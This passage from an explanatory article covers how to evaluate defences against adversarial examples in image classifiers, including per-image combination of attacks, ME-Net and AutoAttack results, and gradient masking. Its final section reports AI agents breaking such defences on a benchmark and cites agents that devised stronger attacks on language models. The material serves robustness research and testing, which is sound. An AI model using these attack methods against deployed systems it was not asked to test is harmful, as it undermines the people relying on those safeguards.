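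The curve of accuracy against the attack budget ε was another warning sign. As ε grew, accuracy fell quickly for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers. With the denoiser, it fell much more slowly and stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker may replace the image with any other image. Waghela and colleagues' 35.71% accuracy at ε = 1 is a warning sign for the same reason.

Results from several attacks should be combined image by image, so that an image counts as correct only if no attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%. Carlini and colleagues ask for this combined figure.

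### Comparing with no filter

For CW and DeepFool, the mean or median size of the change is the figure to compare, and MNIST limits this too. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can achieve a larger median distortion.

The baseline for any filter is the same classifier without the filter, tested under the same perturbation budget and an equally careful attack. If the classifier was trained on the filter's output, the comparison should also include that trained classifier without the filter, because the training may account for part of the gain.

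Tramèr and colleagues' study of ME-Net shows why both comparisons matter. ME-Net deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, and it trains its classifier on such reconstructions. Its designers had attacked it with the identity version of BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack on CIFAR-10 and then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions per step:

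| Classifier behind ME-Net | Original attack | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

An adversarially trained classifier of the same design keeps over 40% accuracy without ME-Net. ME-Net appeared to add up to ten percentage points under the original attack, but it took away at least eight under the better one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak to teach the classifier anything useful about this defence.

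They then removed the filter from the ordinarily trained version and attacked its classifier alone. They couldn't push its accuracy below 10%, although classifiers with ordinary training usually fall to about zero at this budget. Most of the remaining 15% therefore seems to come from training on reconstructed images rather than from reconstructing them at test time.

### What AutoAttack covers

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack, so that researchers wouldn't have to tune settings for every new defence. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a form of the DLR loss that targets each of nine wrong labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth is Square, with 5,000 queries per image. On more than 50 published classifiers, the suite gave lower accuracy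 than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 classifiers the difference was over 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein present the suite as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack would resolve some of the doubts about the MNIST filters. It uses several losses and many steps, and its Square attack can expose misleading gradients. But it attacks only the model the user gives it. A researcher who runs it on the bare classifier and then filters the images is still testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter, though with a stronger attack.

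AutoAttack can also fail on the filtered system itself. Boytsov and colleagues put their denoiser in front of adversarially trained classifiers and chose at random among three of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks plus Square, but 18.2% on adversarial images made on the classifiers without the denoiser. AutoAttack's separate mode for random defences uses only gradient attacks, so it has no query attack to reveal gradient masking. RobustBench, the public ranking based on AutoAttack, doesn't accept random models.

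On defences without these problems, AutoAttack is usually close to the best known attack, but its result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) wrote a program that builds a suite of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one breaks the most additional images per step of computation. The resulting suites matched or beat existing ones on 44 of 45 leading RobustBench defences, and on 29 they set a new lowest accuracy.

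*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems. It names adversarial training as one method that still holds up, though it lowers clean accuracy and works only against the kind of change used in training.

### How much of this an AI agent can do

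Most of these checks are routine programming, so an AI agent could in principle run them on every new filter. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) measured how well language models did this in early 2025. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to perturb the images within a fixed budget, 0.3 for MNIST. It worked in four stages: running the defence on an image, making the whole system differentiable, trying FGSM, and extending that to an iterative attack. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to below half of the clean accuracy.

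The benchmark has 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 taken from real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only six or nine of the real defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and did best on real code, breaking 11 defences. It could run 31 of the real defences, made 22 differentiable, and got FGSM working on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. Much of the difficulty came from the code. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

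In the benchmark, five of the six agents cut the accuracy of a PyTorch version of MagNet, an autoencoder defence, from 71.1% to 0.4% or less. The best attack on a newer defence, a memory-masking autoencoder, lowered its accuracy only from 93.0% to 88.1%. This is only weak evidence that the newer defence is robust, because the same agents failed against most of the real defences.

These success rates are out of date and probably far too low for current agents. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A small MNIST autoencoder is also an easier target than most of the benchmark's targets, because once the code runs, an attack needs only the last two of the four stages.
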